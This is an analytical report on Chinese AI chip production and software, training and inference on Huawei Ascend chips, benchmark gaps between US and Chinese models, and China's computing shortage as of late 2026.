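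The team divided the model differently, coordinated the Ascends better with the servers' CPUs and rewrote important kernels. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, so each chip did almost three times as much useful work. A 910C at that level does as much useful work as an H100 at about 27% utilisation. The team compared only versions of its own system and did not train the same model on Nvidia chips.

#### Nvidia-style programming in the Ascend 950

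Huawei changed the hardware of the Ascend 950 to make it easier to program. Earlier Ascends apply each instruction to a whole block of numbers, so programmers have to arrange the data in suitable blocks. On Nvidia's chips, a programmer can write instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs them in thousands of parallel threads on different data. The 950 supports this style, called SIMT, as well as the older one. SIMT should make irregular operations easier to write, and engineers who know Nvidia's CUDA will find it familiar. The Ascend still can't run Nvidia programs unchanged, because they also depend on Nvidia's compiler and libraries.

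#### Open code and compatibility layers

Huawei has made many parts of CANN open source, so outside engineers can fix slow kernels. It is also connecting Ascend chips to widely used tools, including PyTorch and the inference program vLLM. In September 2026 it published the code it used to pre-train and fine-tune its openPangu-2.0 model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

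Compatibility layers let developers write a program once and run it on several makers' chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has built one, FlagOS, that supports 35 chips from 21 companies. Chi and Xu (2026) say in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of these chips within a day. But a model that runs on a chip may still run slowly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was running on Ascend chips at 11.67% utilisation before months of tuning showed what the chips were capable of.

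Chips compatible with established foreign software also need this work. Sugon's K100 chip supports programs written for ROCm, the American company AMD's alternative to CUDA. The developers of the image generator JuZhou 1.0 trained it on 224 of these chips, but *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) says the adaptation took "substantial software engineering" with Sugon's help.

### The record of training on Chinese chips

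Pre-training is the hardest test for Chinese chips. It creates a model from scratch, usually by running thousands of chips together for weeks. A failed link can stop the run, and small calculation errors can build up until the model stops improving. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually takes much less computing. Inference runs a finished model without further training, and a broken server may affect only some users.

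DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

#### Pre-training

By then, some companies had already completed large pre-training runs. China Telecom, a state-owned company, trained a family of models on Ascend chips, the largest with more than a trillion parameters, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), published in November, describes the company's next series in more detail. China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to pre-train a model that has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

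China Telecom's engineers adapted the model to the chip. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at other calculations and in memory bandwidth, so the engineers chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which increased training speed by about 10%. They also kept the most frequent data exchanges within each of Huawei's large systems and sent only combined updates over the slower links between them.

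In tests on 1,024 chips, this arrangement shortened each training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, and two further changes cut it to 24.5 seconds. Reserving some cores in the servers' ordinary processors for training raised speed by 1–2% on 512 Ascends and by 5–10% on 8,192, where one late server can delay many others.

The finished model seems capable. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the model came third in both coding and agent tasks on the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese test suite. But China Telecom's measurements of training speed compare Ascend systems with each other, so they do not show how much longer the run took than it would have on Nvidia chips.

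Other claims are less detailed. Chi and Xu report that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on 50,000 Chinese chips, but don't name the type. They also say that ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on local chips, and according to Shen, a growing number of laboratories are experimenting with such chips for earlier phases of training.

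In these accounts, "domestic" means that a Chinese company designed the chip. Many 910Cs contain foreign parts, so training a model on them does not show that China could make the same system alone.

#### Fine-tuning

The Shenzhen team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model DeepSeek had already created, which was a smaller achievement than pre-training a model of that size. The team first trained it on texts about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples. The model's average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

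The cluster had 1,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. A Shenzhen government statement reported in 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) lists Huawei as one of several participants. Whether Huawei led the team or only took part, the team had help from the chip's maker that an ordinary customer might not get.

### How Chinese laboratories could speed up CANN

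Nvidia owes much of its software lead to its customers. Leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and find slow kernels, compiler problems and network bottlenecks. Nvidia then fixes the software and uses what it learned to design its next chips. The improvements attract more customers, who find more problems for Nvidia to fix.

Huawei could benefit from the same loop. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, which gives them a strong reason to get more out of each chip, and export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. Many of them publish their models and code, so Huawei and other users can learn from their solutions. DeepSeek's Ascend code is an important example because it comes from a commercial service with real traffic. Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that developers had for years tuned most inference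 software for CUDA and left Huawei to adapt it.

AI can also speed up this work. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to optimise Ascend kernels, a job that otherwise needs scarce specialists. If such agents become good enough, Huawei will need fewer years of experience to match CUDA. But Nvidia's engineers can use the same methods, and Nvidia's systems also have room for improvement. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second per chip, depending on the inference software.

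Some of Huawei's gains may also be hard to carry over to newer chips. China Telecom designed its model around the weaknesses of the 910C, and engineers may have to repeat part of that work for the 950 because it has different memory and a different programming style.

Market figures fit Epoch AI's view that Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 572,000. Nvidia remained the largest supplier despite US controls on what it could sell. Its shipments had fallen by 44% in a year, but Washington and Beijing both restrict its sales, so the fall does not show that customers now prefer Huawei's Ascend chips. A laboratory that could buy either chip freely and chose to pre-train its main model on Ascend would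 be much better evidence that Huawei's systems and software had become competitive.

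## Why might benchmark scores be slow to show a narrowing hardware gap?

Progress in Chinese factories could take more than a year to affect benchmark scores, because a laboratory has to receive the extra chips and train a new model on them. Even then, the effect could be hard to see, since doubling a laboratory's computing power may raise its model's score by only a few points. Chinese models' scores can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to Chinese chipmaking, such as better training methods or access to Nvidia chips abroad.

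### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its data from 1 September 2026, the highest-scoring US model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and the highest-scoring Chinese model is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 157.3.

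The gap was about 5 points. K3, released in July 2026, scored between two OpenAI models that had set records in February and March, which puts it four to five months behind. Epoch AI had earlier found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests. It estimates one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty:

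chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) converts ability into a score on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer model from a Beijing company.

| Chinese model | Released | Measure | Similar US model | Months behind |
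|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro (February and March 2026) | 4 to 5 |

CAISI's gaps are longer mostly because it tested earlier models. On the ECI, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also score just below GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

Evaluators disagree about the trend. The Decoder reported after the V4 Pro test that CAISI's data show the gap widening, while an independent index shows it roughly constant. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sees it narrowing for open models, which anyone can download. The institute puts them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

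Percentages can make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% in October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). K3's ECI score is also only 3% below Fable 5's, but the US record takes more than four months to rise by that much. A percentage of an ECI score means very little because the ECI has no natural zero.

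US companies have released stronger models since September. Epoch AI's trend line puts the record at about 169 in early December, so a Chinese model would now need about 164 to be as close to the record as K3 was. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 by March 2027. US models passed 160 in April 2026, so a Chinese model that first reached it in March 2027 would be 11 months behind, further than K3 was.

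### From a better factory to a better score

Suppose that in April 2027 CXMT starts getting more working HBM dies from each wafer. The table shows what happens to the extra memory until it affects a benchmark score.

| Step | Time needed | Basis | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn new wafers into finished Ascends | 5 months | Epoch AI's modelling assumption | September 2027 |
| Collect, install and test a cluster | 4 months | illustrative | January 2028 |
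| Pre-train a model | 3 months | illustrative | April 2028 |
| Fine-tune and test it | 2 months | illustrative | June 2028 |
| Evaluate the released model | 1 month | dates of recent evaluations | July 2028 |

The whole process takes 15 months. Only the length of the last step is based on recorded dates. CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the model came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) took a week but covered much less. If the three illustrative steps took five months in total instead of nine, the score would arrive after 11 months, and if they took 15 months, it would arrive after 21.

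Building the cluster could easily take longer than four months. If the better yield added 20,000 Ascends a month and one laboratory got half of them, the laboratory would need five months just to collect 50,000, the number of Chinese chips Meituan reportedly used to train LongCat-2.0. But better stacking would reach customers sooner than better dies, because it would also help with dies that CXMT had already made.

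A lab may also be in the middle of a training run when the chips arrive. DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 twelve months after K2. If chips arrive at a random point in a cycle of that length, the next cycle begins six to eight months later on average.

Laboratories can avoid some of this delay by using new chips to improve a model they already have. DeepSeek released an update to V4 Pro in August 2026, less than four months after the original, and raised the model's ECI score from 149.2 to 155.2. The US record takes about five months to rise by that much.

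US models also improve in the meantime. At 14 points a year, the record would rise by about 17 points over the example's 15 months. Chinese models would have to gain as much just to keep the gap the same, and any benefit from CXMT's better yield would be a small part of their total gain.

### How much a doubling of computing power adds

Scores tend to rise by a certain number of points each time training compute (the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model) doubles. It is therefore useful to express the hardware gap in doublings. For the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's in 2026,

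log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 doublings

If Huawei doubled its output relative to Nvidia's, the gap would still be 12.5-fold. Measured in doublings, it would have shrunk by only about a fifth, to 3.6.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much benchmark scores change when training compute doubles. Meta trained the three sizes in 2024 with similar methods and roughly the same amount of text, so training compute grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

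| Model | Parameters (billions) | ECI | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 115.4 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 125.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 129.0 | 1.4 |

At these rates, doubling a Chinese model's training compute would add 1.4 to 3.2 points, as much as the US record rises in one to three months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or about 2.5 points either side of its score. The gain from one doubling could therefore be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

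The rates may differ for 2026 models because laboratories now spend much more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the successful ones.

### Chips that do not train the best model

New chips raise a laboratory's top benchmark score only if it uses them to improve its best model. Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them to train that model. If it buys another 50,000 to serve customers, its total computing power doubles but its top score stays the same.

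Many of the chips Huawei now makes are better suited to serving customers than to training models. Half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, whose slow memory is a handicap when generating the huge numbers of long answers that reinforcement learning requires.

Other chips go to experiments. Researchers train many small models to find out which methods work, then use the best methods in a large one. More chips for experiments could eventually raise scores a lot, but only after researchers have found a better method and trained another large model with it.

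More inference chips can sometimes raise scores directly, because many models do better when they reason for longer. CAISI limits this effect with a budget for each task. On PortBench, its private programming test, every model gets the equivalent of a million tokens. A laboratory with more chips therefore cannot improve its PortBench result by using more computing power on each answer.

### What changes scores without new factories

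The gap on the ECI has changed much faster than Chinese chipmaking has. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for the best model from each country at five dates.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 6.6 |
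| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 10.7 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

The benchmark gap almost quadrupled between July 2025 and April 2026, while Huawei was increasing production. It then halved in 12 weeks, less time than a factory needs to turn a memory wafer into a finished Ascend chip. Release dates explain part of these swings, since a lab can fall behind for months and catch up on the day it releases a model.

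The gap can also look larger in points than in months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points but only four months. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, but the US record rose unusually fast over the winter.

#### Better methods and rivals' answers

Better training methods can raise a score on the same hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained about 6 points between April and July 2025, although Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both versions. The listed figure may leave out some of the later training, but that training probably used little compute compared with the original run.

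Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is more controversial. It lets a laboratory benefit from computing power that a rival has paid for. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation was clearly part of K3's success but far from all of it, and notes that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from US ones.

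K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so its score may be due in good part to computing power. That would not show that the power came from Chinese chips.

#### Foreign chips

A Chinese laboratory can improve its benchmark score by training on Nvidia chips that it imports or rents abroad, without any progress at SMIC or CXMT. Conversely, if the US rental rule of November 2026 takes away much of this rented capacity, Chinese models could fall further behind in 2027 even as Chinese factories improve.

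Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months, and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and chip software, and a crackdown on distillation. Only the chips and software directly concern Chinese hardware, so a nine-month gap would not by itself show that Chinese chipmaking had stalled.

### Tests that hide part of the gap

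Score differences shrink on tests that are easy for both models. Under CAISI's formula, a model with 14 times another model's odds of solving a problem would score 92% on a test where the weaker model scored 44%. On a test where the weaker model scored 97%, the stronger one would score 99.8%, so the same difference in ability would produce a lead of less than 3 points.

CAISI's results have a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 78% to 44% on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems, it won by only 100% to 97%. An average that includes many easy tests will make two models look closer than they are.

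The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old US models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some private so that laboratories could not train on them.

K3 looked even better in public rankings. It beat Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding test, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. These tests cover only one field, but they show that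 a model can do well in one ranking and still be far behind at other tasks.

Rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, ranked K3 third in the world, but RANE (2026) points out that the ranking did not include Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available. CAISI did test an early version, Mythos Preview. It scored 57% on a benchmark of software exploits, while the best public US model in the comparison scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Including Mythos almost doubles the US lead over GLM-5.2 on that test, but on most of CAISI's other tests Mythos scored only slightly above or below the best public model.

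### Do scores follow computing power closely enough?

One can still reasonably argue for using scores as the main measure of the hardware gap. The United States has far more computing power, and US companies have held the ECI record since 2023. The Llama 3.1 models also show that more training compute produces higher scores when the methods stay the same. If China's computing power relative to that of the United States rose several-fold and stayed there for years, its scores would probably improve.

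The relationship is much weaker between companies, because their methods differ. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three models released within a month of each other, along with the ECI scores it published with them.

| Model | Company | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 66 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 500 | 147.4 |

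Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as the Qwen model and scored only 2 points higher. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored higher. Epoch AI calls the compute estimates for the two US models speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for compute and scores to be closely related across these three models.

These differences make it almost impossible to work backwards from a score to computing power. The 5-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 gives very different answers depending on which models set the value of a doubling:

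| Comparison used | Points per doubling | Implied gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 3.2 | 3-fold |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking and GPT-5 | 1.25 | 17-fold |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking and Grok 4 | 0.3 | more than 60,000-fold |

Benchmark gaps also don't closely track differences in investment. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%, although US private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Private investment excludes Chinese state funding, so the difference in total resources was probably smaller.

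Benchmark scores would be better evidence about hardware if laboratories published how much compute they used and where it came from. Many no longer do, and Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for leading US models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

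## Where would more Chinese computing power show up in practice?

More computing power would probably first bring looser usage limits, lower prices and more experiments at Chinese laboratories. In late 2026, companies are still rationing their services, and Alibaba's chief executive expects the shortage of computing power to be worst in 2027 and 2028. Chinese chips are already easing it for inference, but new US rules are making it worse for training.

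### Limits on users

In mid-November 2026, DeepSeek began limiting free use of its app and website, and told users it had too little computing power. Some people reached their daily limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). DeepSeek also cut the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and stopped users from continuing conversations that had been idle for seven days, or in some cases 72 hours. The app read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long files, as 财新网 reported in *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

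南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) cites an analysis that DeepSeek wanted to free the memory taken up by stored results from idle conversations so that active users could use it. The newspaper also counted ten service faults between the start of October and 16 November. Most slowed answers or caused some requests to fail, but one on 15 October disrupted the app and the developer service for more than four hours. Observers only suspect that a chip shortage caused the faults, so the faults are weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own notices.

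Demand has also grown quickly. Weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, according to *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (刘, 2026). A company can therefore run short of computing power even while it is adding chips. DeepSeek may also have commercial motives for limiting free users, since the limits do not apply to its paid developer service and there are signs that it is preparing a subscription.

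*没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (张, 2026) reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new users after it released Kimi K3 in July, because it lacked computing power. The article links a price rise for DeepSeek's V4 Pro to the same shortage.

Prices for Nvidia hardware have risen much further. *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (李炤锋, 2026) reports that in November a server with eight B300s cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in China, five times as much as at the start of the year, and that buyers could not find a steady supply even at that price. That is about $375,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, while Epoch AI puts the normal price of a B300 at about $40,000. The B300 is too powerful to qualify for the relaxed US licensing policy, so its price in China mainly reflects how hard it is to get foreign chips.

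### Later models and fewer experiments

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the company's next model might take longer because it could get less advanced computing power, whether it built data centres or rented abroad (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*). The US rental rule matters because Chinese companies had trained many of their largest models overseas, in clusters of up to nearly 100,000 chips. *国产算力 涉过那条河* (孔, 2026), a 21st Century Business Herald investigation, reports that one company has already cancelled plans for a foreign site with 100,000 chips.

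The shortage also affects research that outsiders never see. A researcher at a leading Chinese model company told 李炤锋 that it can take half a day to secure one or two servers for an experiment. He said the company could still pool its chips to train one large model but could not easily run several attempts at once, so a failed run would delay everything after it. Having ten times as many chips would let the company try ten times as many ideas.

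Researchers at the big internet companies were better off, though not all felt they had enough computing power. One could use more than 1,000 chips at peak and thought that even ten times as many might not be enough for large experiments. Another had enough for current work and chose Nvidia's weaker H20 for some tests, because they would have used only about 40% of a newer chip's capacity. These are only a few anonymous interviews, but they are consistent with a shortage that is worst for independent laboratories.

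Companies have responded by sending much of their everyday traffic to smaller and more efficient models, such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Flash, and keeping the large ones for harder work. They still make large models, including Kimi K3, the largest open model in the world.

### Where Chinese chips already help

Inference is moving to Chinese chips faster than training is. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has about 100,000 Chinese chips for inference and uses them to serve all GLM-5.3-Flash traffic, according to 张. Alibaba's model platform also serves customers on Chinese chips, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：平头哥自研AI芯片加速放量* (2026). ByteDance planned to buy 50,000 inference chips from the Chinese designer Iluvatar for its Doubao assistant, according to 谢's *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026).

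Lau said that domestic chips could fully meet Tencent's inference needs. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, added that the chips now produce far more tokens than the company had expected a year earlier. Both men had an interest in reassuring investors, but DeepSeek's figures also suggest that Chinese chips are useful for inference.

赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that a rival chip, probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, earned 318.1 yuan (about $48) an hour. The Ascend 950DT earned 118 yuan, 37% as much, which is a larger gap than DeepSeek's October figure implied. If prices were the same and the traffic was similar, the rival chip served about 2.7 times as much. That ratio is much smaller than the B300's lead over the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic and closer to the B300's twofold lead in memory bandwidth.

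More Chinese inference chips can also help training indirectly, because a company that serves its models on Huawei's Ascend chips can keep its Nvidia chips for training new ones. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 mostly on rented H200s and uses Huawei chips mainly for inference. Alibaba, by contrast, is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own unit, T-Head, and expects them to handle very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

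Shipments show the same shift. Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 47% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia had 34%, according to IDC figures cited by Zhang. These are shares of the number of chips, so they understate Nvidia's share of computing power.

#### Shortage beside idle data centres

Some Chinese data centres have capacity that nobody wants. 孔 cites industry estimates that China uses less than 70% of its computing resources overall, and that some new centres use less than 30% of theirs. Local governments often bought weaker chips that cannot train large models or handle long conversations, and did not hire enough engineers to tune the software. A count of installed chips can therefore overstate China's usable computing power.

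### Spending and forecasts

Tencent's capital spending rose to 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, from 13 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500%* (2026). The increase looks especially large because Tencent spent less than planned in 2025, when it said it could not get enough AI chips. An industry expert quoted by 孔 estimates that ByteDance will spend about 450 billion yuan in 2026, but it still rents 60% to 70% of its computing power.

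Spending does not show how many chips a company receives. If a company spends six times as much but prices double, it gets only three times as much equipment. Tencent's spending total also includes land and offices. Lau expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall sharply in 2028.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in August that the industry did not expect the shortage of computing power to ease much before 2030, according to 观察者网's *阿里CEO：AI算力投入预计在三年内回本* (2026). In November he said that 2027 and 2028 would be the tightest years, as 陈 (2026) reports in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年*. Alibaba will give its best chips to model training first, and will put its own models ahead of its partners' models.

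Wu also said that domestic computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected, and that more of it would help the company's cloud revenue grow by over 50% a year from the second half of 2028. Alibaba has a reason to be optimistic in public, since T-Head has confidentially applied to list its shares. But his two forecasts are compatible, because Chinese supply can grow quickly while demand grows even faster.

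TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to reach 5 million in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, according to Zhang. Daily token use rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. At that pace, it would almost quadruple in a year. Another count put it at about 500 trillion in June, though part of that increase may come from a different counting method. Better software lets each chip process more tokens, so chip supply does not have to grow as fast as token use, but there is little sign in these figures that the shortage of computing power will ease broadly before 2028.

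### Why agents need so much inference

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and checking the results. At each step it rereads the instructions and its earlier work. A task can therefore use hundreds of thousands of tokens, or more than a million, while a simple exchange uses a few thousand. Long reasoning also uses many tokens, because the model may write thousands before giving a short answer.

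Token use by AI agents adds up quickly. In mid-November, Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users, according to a headline in 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), and processed more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to a headline listed by 郑. That is roughly 10 million tokens per user per day, though much of it is probably text that the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation.

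The growth of AI agents has shifted companies' chip needs towards inference. Industry experts had expected inference to overtake training in 2027, but Moonshot was already using three times as much computing power for inference as for training in the first half of 2026, according to 孔. IDC and the server maker Inspur expect the number of agents active each day worldwide to rise from 79 million in 2026 to 2.2 billion in 2030.

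### How many users 100,000 Ascends could serve

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate. With V4.1 Flash, each Ascend 950DT assigned to prefill reads 26,030 new tokens a second, and the average request contains 98,440 tokens, of which 97.2% are already stored from earlier requests. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives these numbers but not how many tokens a chip can write. The example assumes 1,000 a second, which lies between the 538 and 1,943 that Zuo and colleagues measured for a different model on the Ascend 910C. Then

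chip time per request = new input tokens / 26,030 + output tokens / 1,000

A chip that is busy half the time on average, because demand falls at night, provides 43,200 seconds of work a day.

| Type of use | Requests per day | New input tokens | Output tokens | Chip time per request | Users or agents per chip | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 20 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.58 seconds | 3,700 | 370 million |
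| Chat with long reasoning | 20 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10.1 seconds | 210 | 21 million |
| Office agent | 100 | 2,800 | 500 | 0.61 seconds | 710 | 71 million |
| Agent working eight hours | 2,880 | 2,800 | 500 | 0.61 seconds | 25 | 2.5 million |

The numbers of requests and lengths of answers are illustrative. The office agent uses about 10 million tokens a day, as the average WorkBuddy user does, and the agent in the last row takes a step every ten seconds. The same chips that could serve 370 million people with short chats could run only 2.5 million of these full-time agents. An extra 100,000 chips could therefore end rationing for a chat app but make little difference in a country where companies want agents for millions of workers.

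Without stored text, the chips would have to process all 98,440 tokens again at every step. Each request would then take about seven times as long, and a chip could run only three or four full-time agents. With stored text but a writing speed of 500 tokens a second instead of 1,000, each chip could run about 14.

These estimates are for one of DeepSeek's smaller models. A model that uses ten times as many parameters per token would serve roughly a tenth as many people. At the ratio in DeepSeek's revenue figures, 100,000 of the rival chips could run about 6.7 million full-time agents on the same DeepSeek model.

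### Chinese models and chips abroad

Chinese open-weight models are popular outside China because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

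This adoption is weak evidence about Chinese hardware. A company that downloads a model runs it on its own or rented chips, which in the United States are usually American designs. Even a popular Chinese model may therefore need no Chinese chips after its release, and it may have been trained on Nvidia chips.

Foreign customers' use of a model on servers in China is better evidence. 张 points to Ox-Alpha, a Zhipu model released anonymously, which processed 62 trillion tokens through a foreign platform. That traffic is evidence for Chinese chips only if it ran on them, which the article implies but does not state.

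Exports of Ascend systems would be more direct evidence, but the known early efforts were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Ascend chips, but withdrew the statement a day later. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older Ascends to customers in the Gulf and Thailand. Buyers also face legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules.

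Huawei has little reason to export many chips while Chinese companies are competing for them. An order for 3,000 chips is only 0.2% of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. Larger exports could mean the shortage at home had eased, but Beijing might also accept a shortage to win foreign customers.

### Government and military use

A secure supply of chips can matter more to the Chinese state than having the fastest ones. A ministry or military unit may need to keep its data inside the country, replace broken equipment for years and avoid depending on a foreign supplier that could cut it off. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Such a rule gives Chinese chip designers customers even when Nvidia's chips are better.

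Procurement records suggest that the Chinese military once depended heavily on American chip designs. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in the military's public purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. The study predates the export controls of October 2022, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure their effect.

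Chinese military tenders from 2025 suggest a gradual shift to domestic hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, examined several hundred of them and found more contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters reported his analysis that October, but also found that Chinese military researchers were still using Nvidia chips. Public tenders leave out secret purchases, and a contractor's claim does not prove which chips it delivers.

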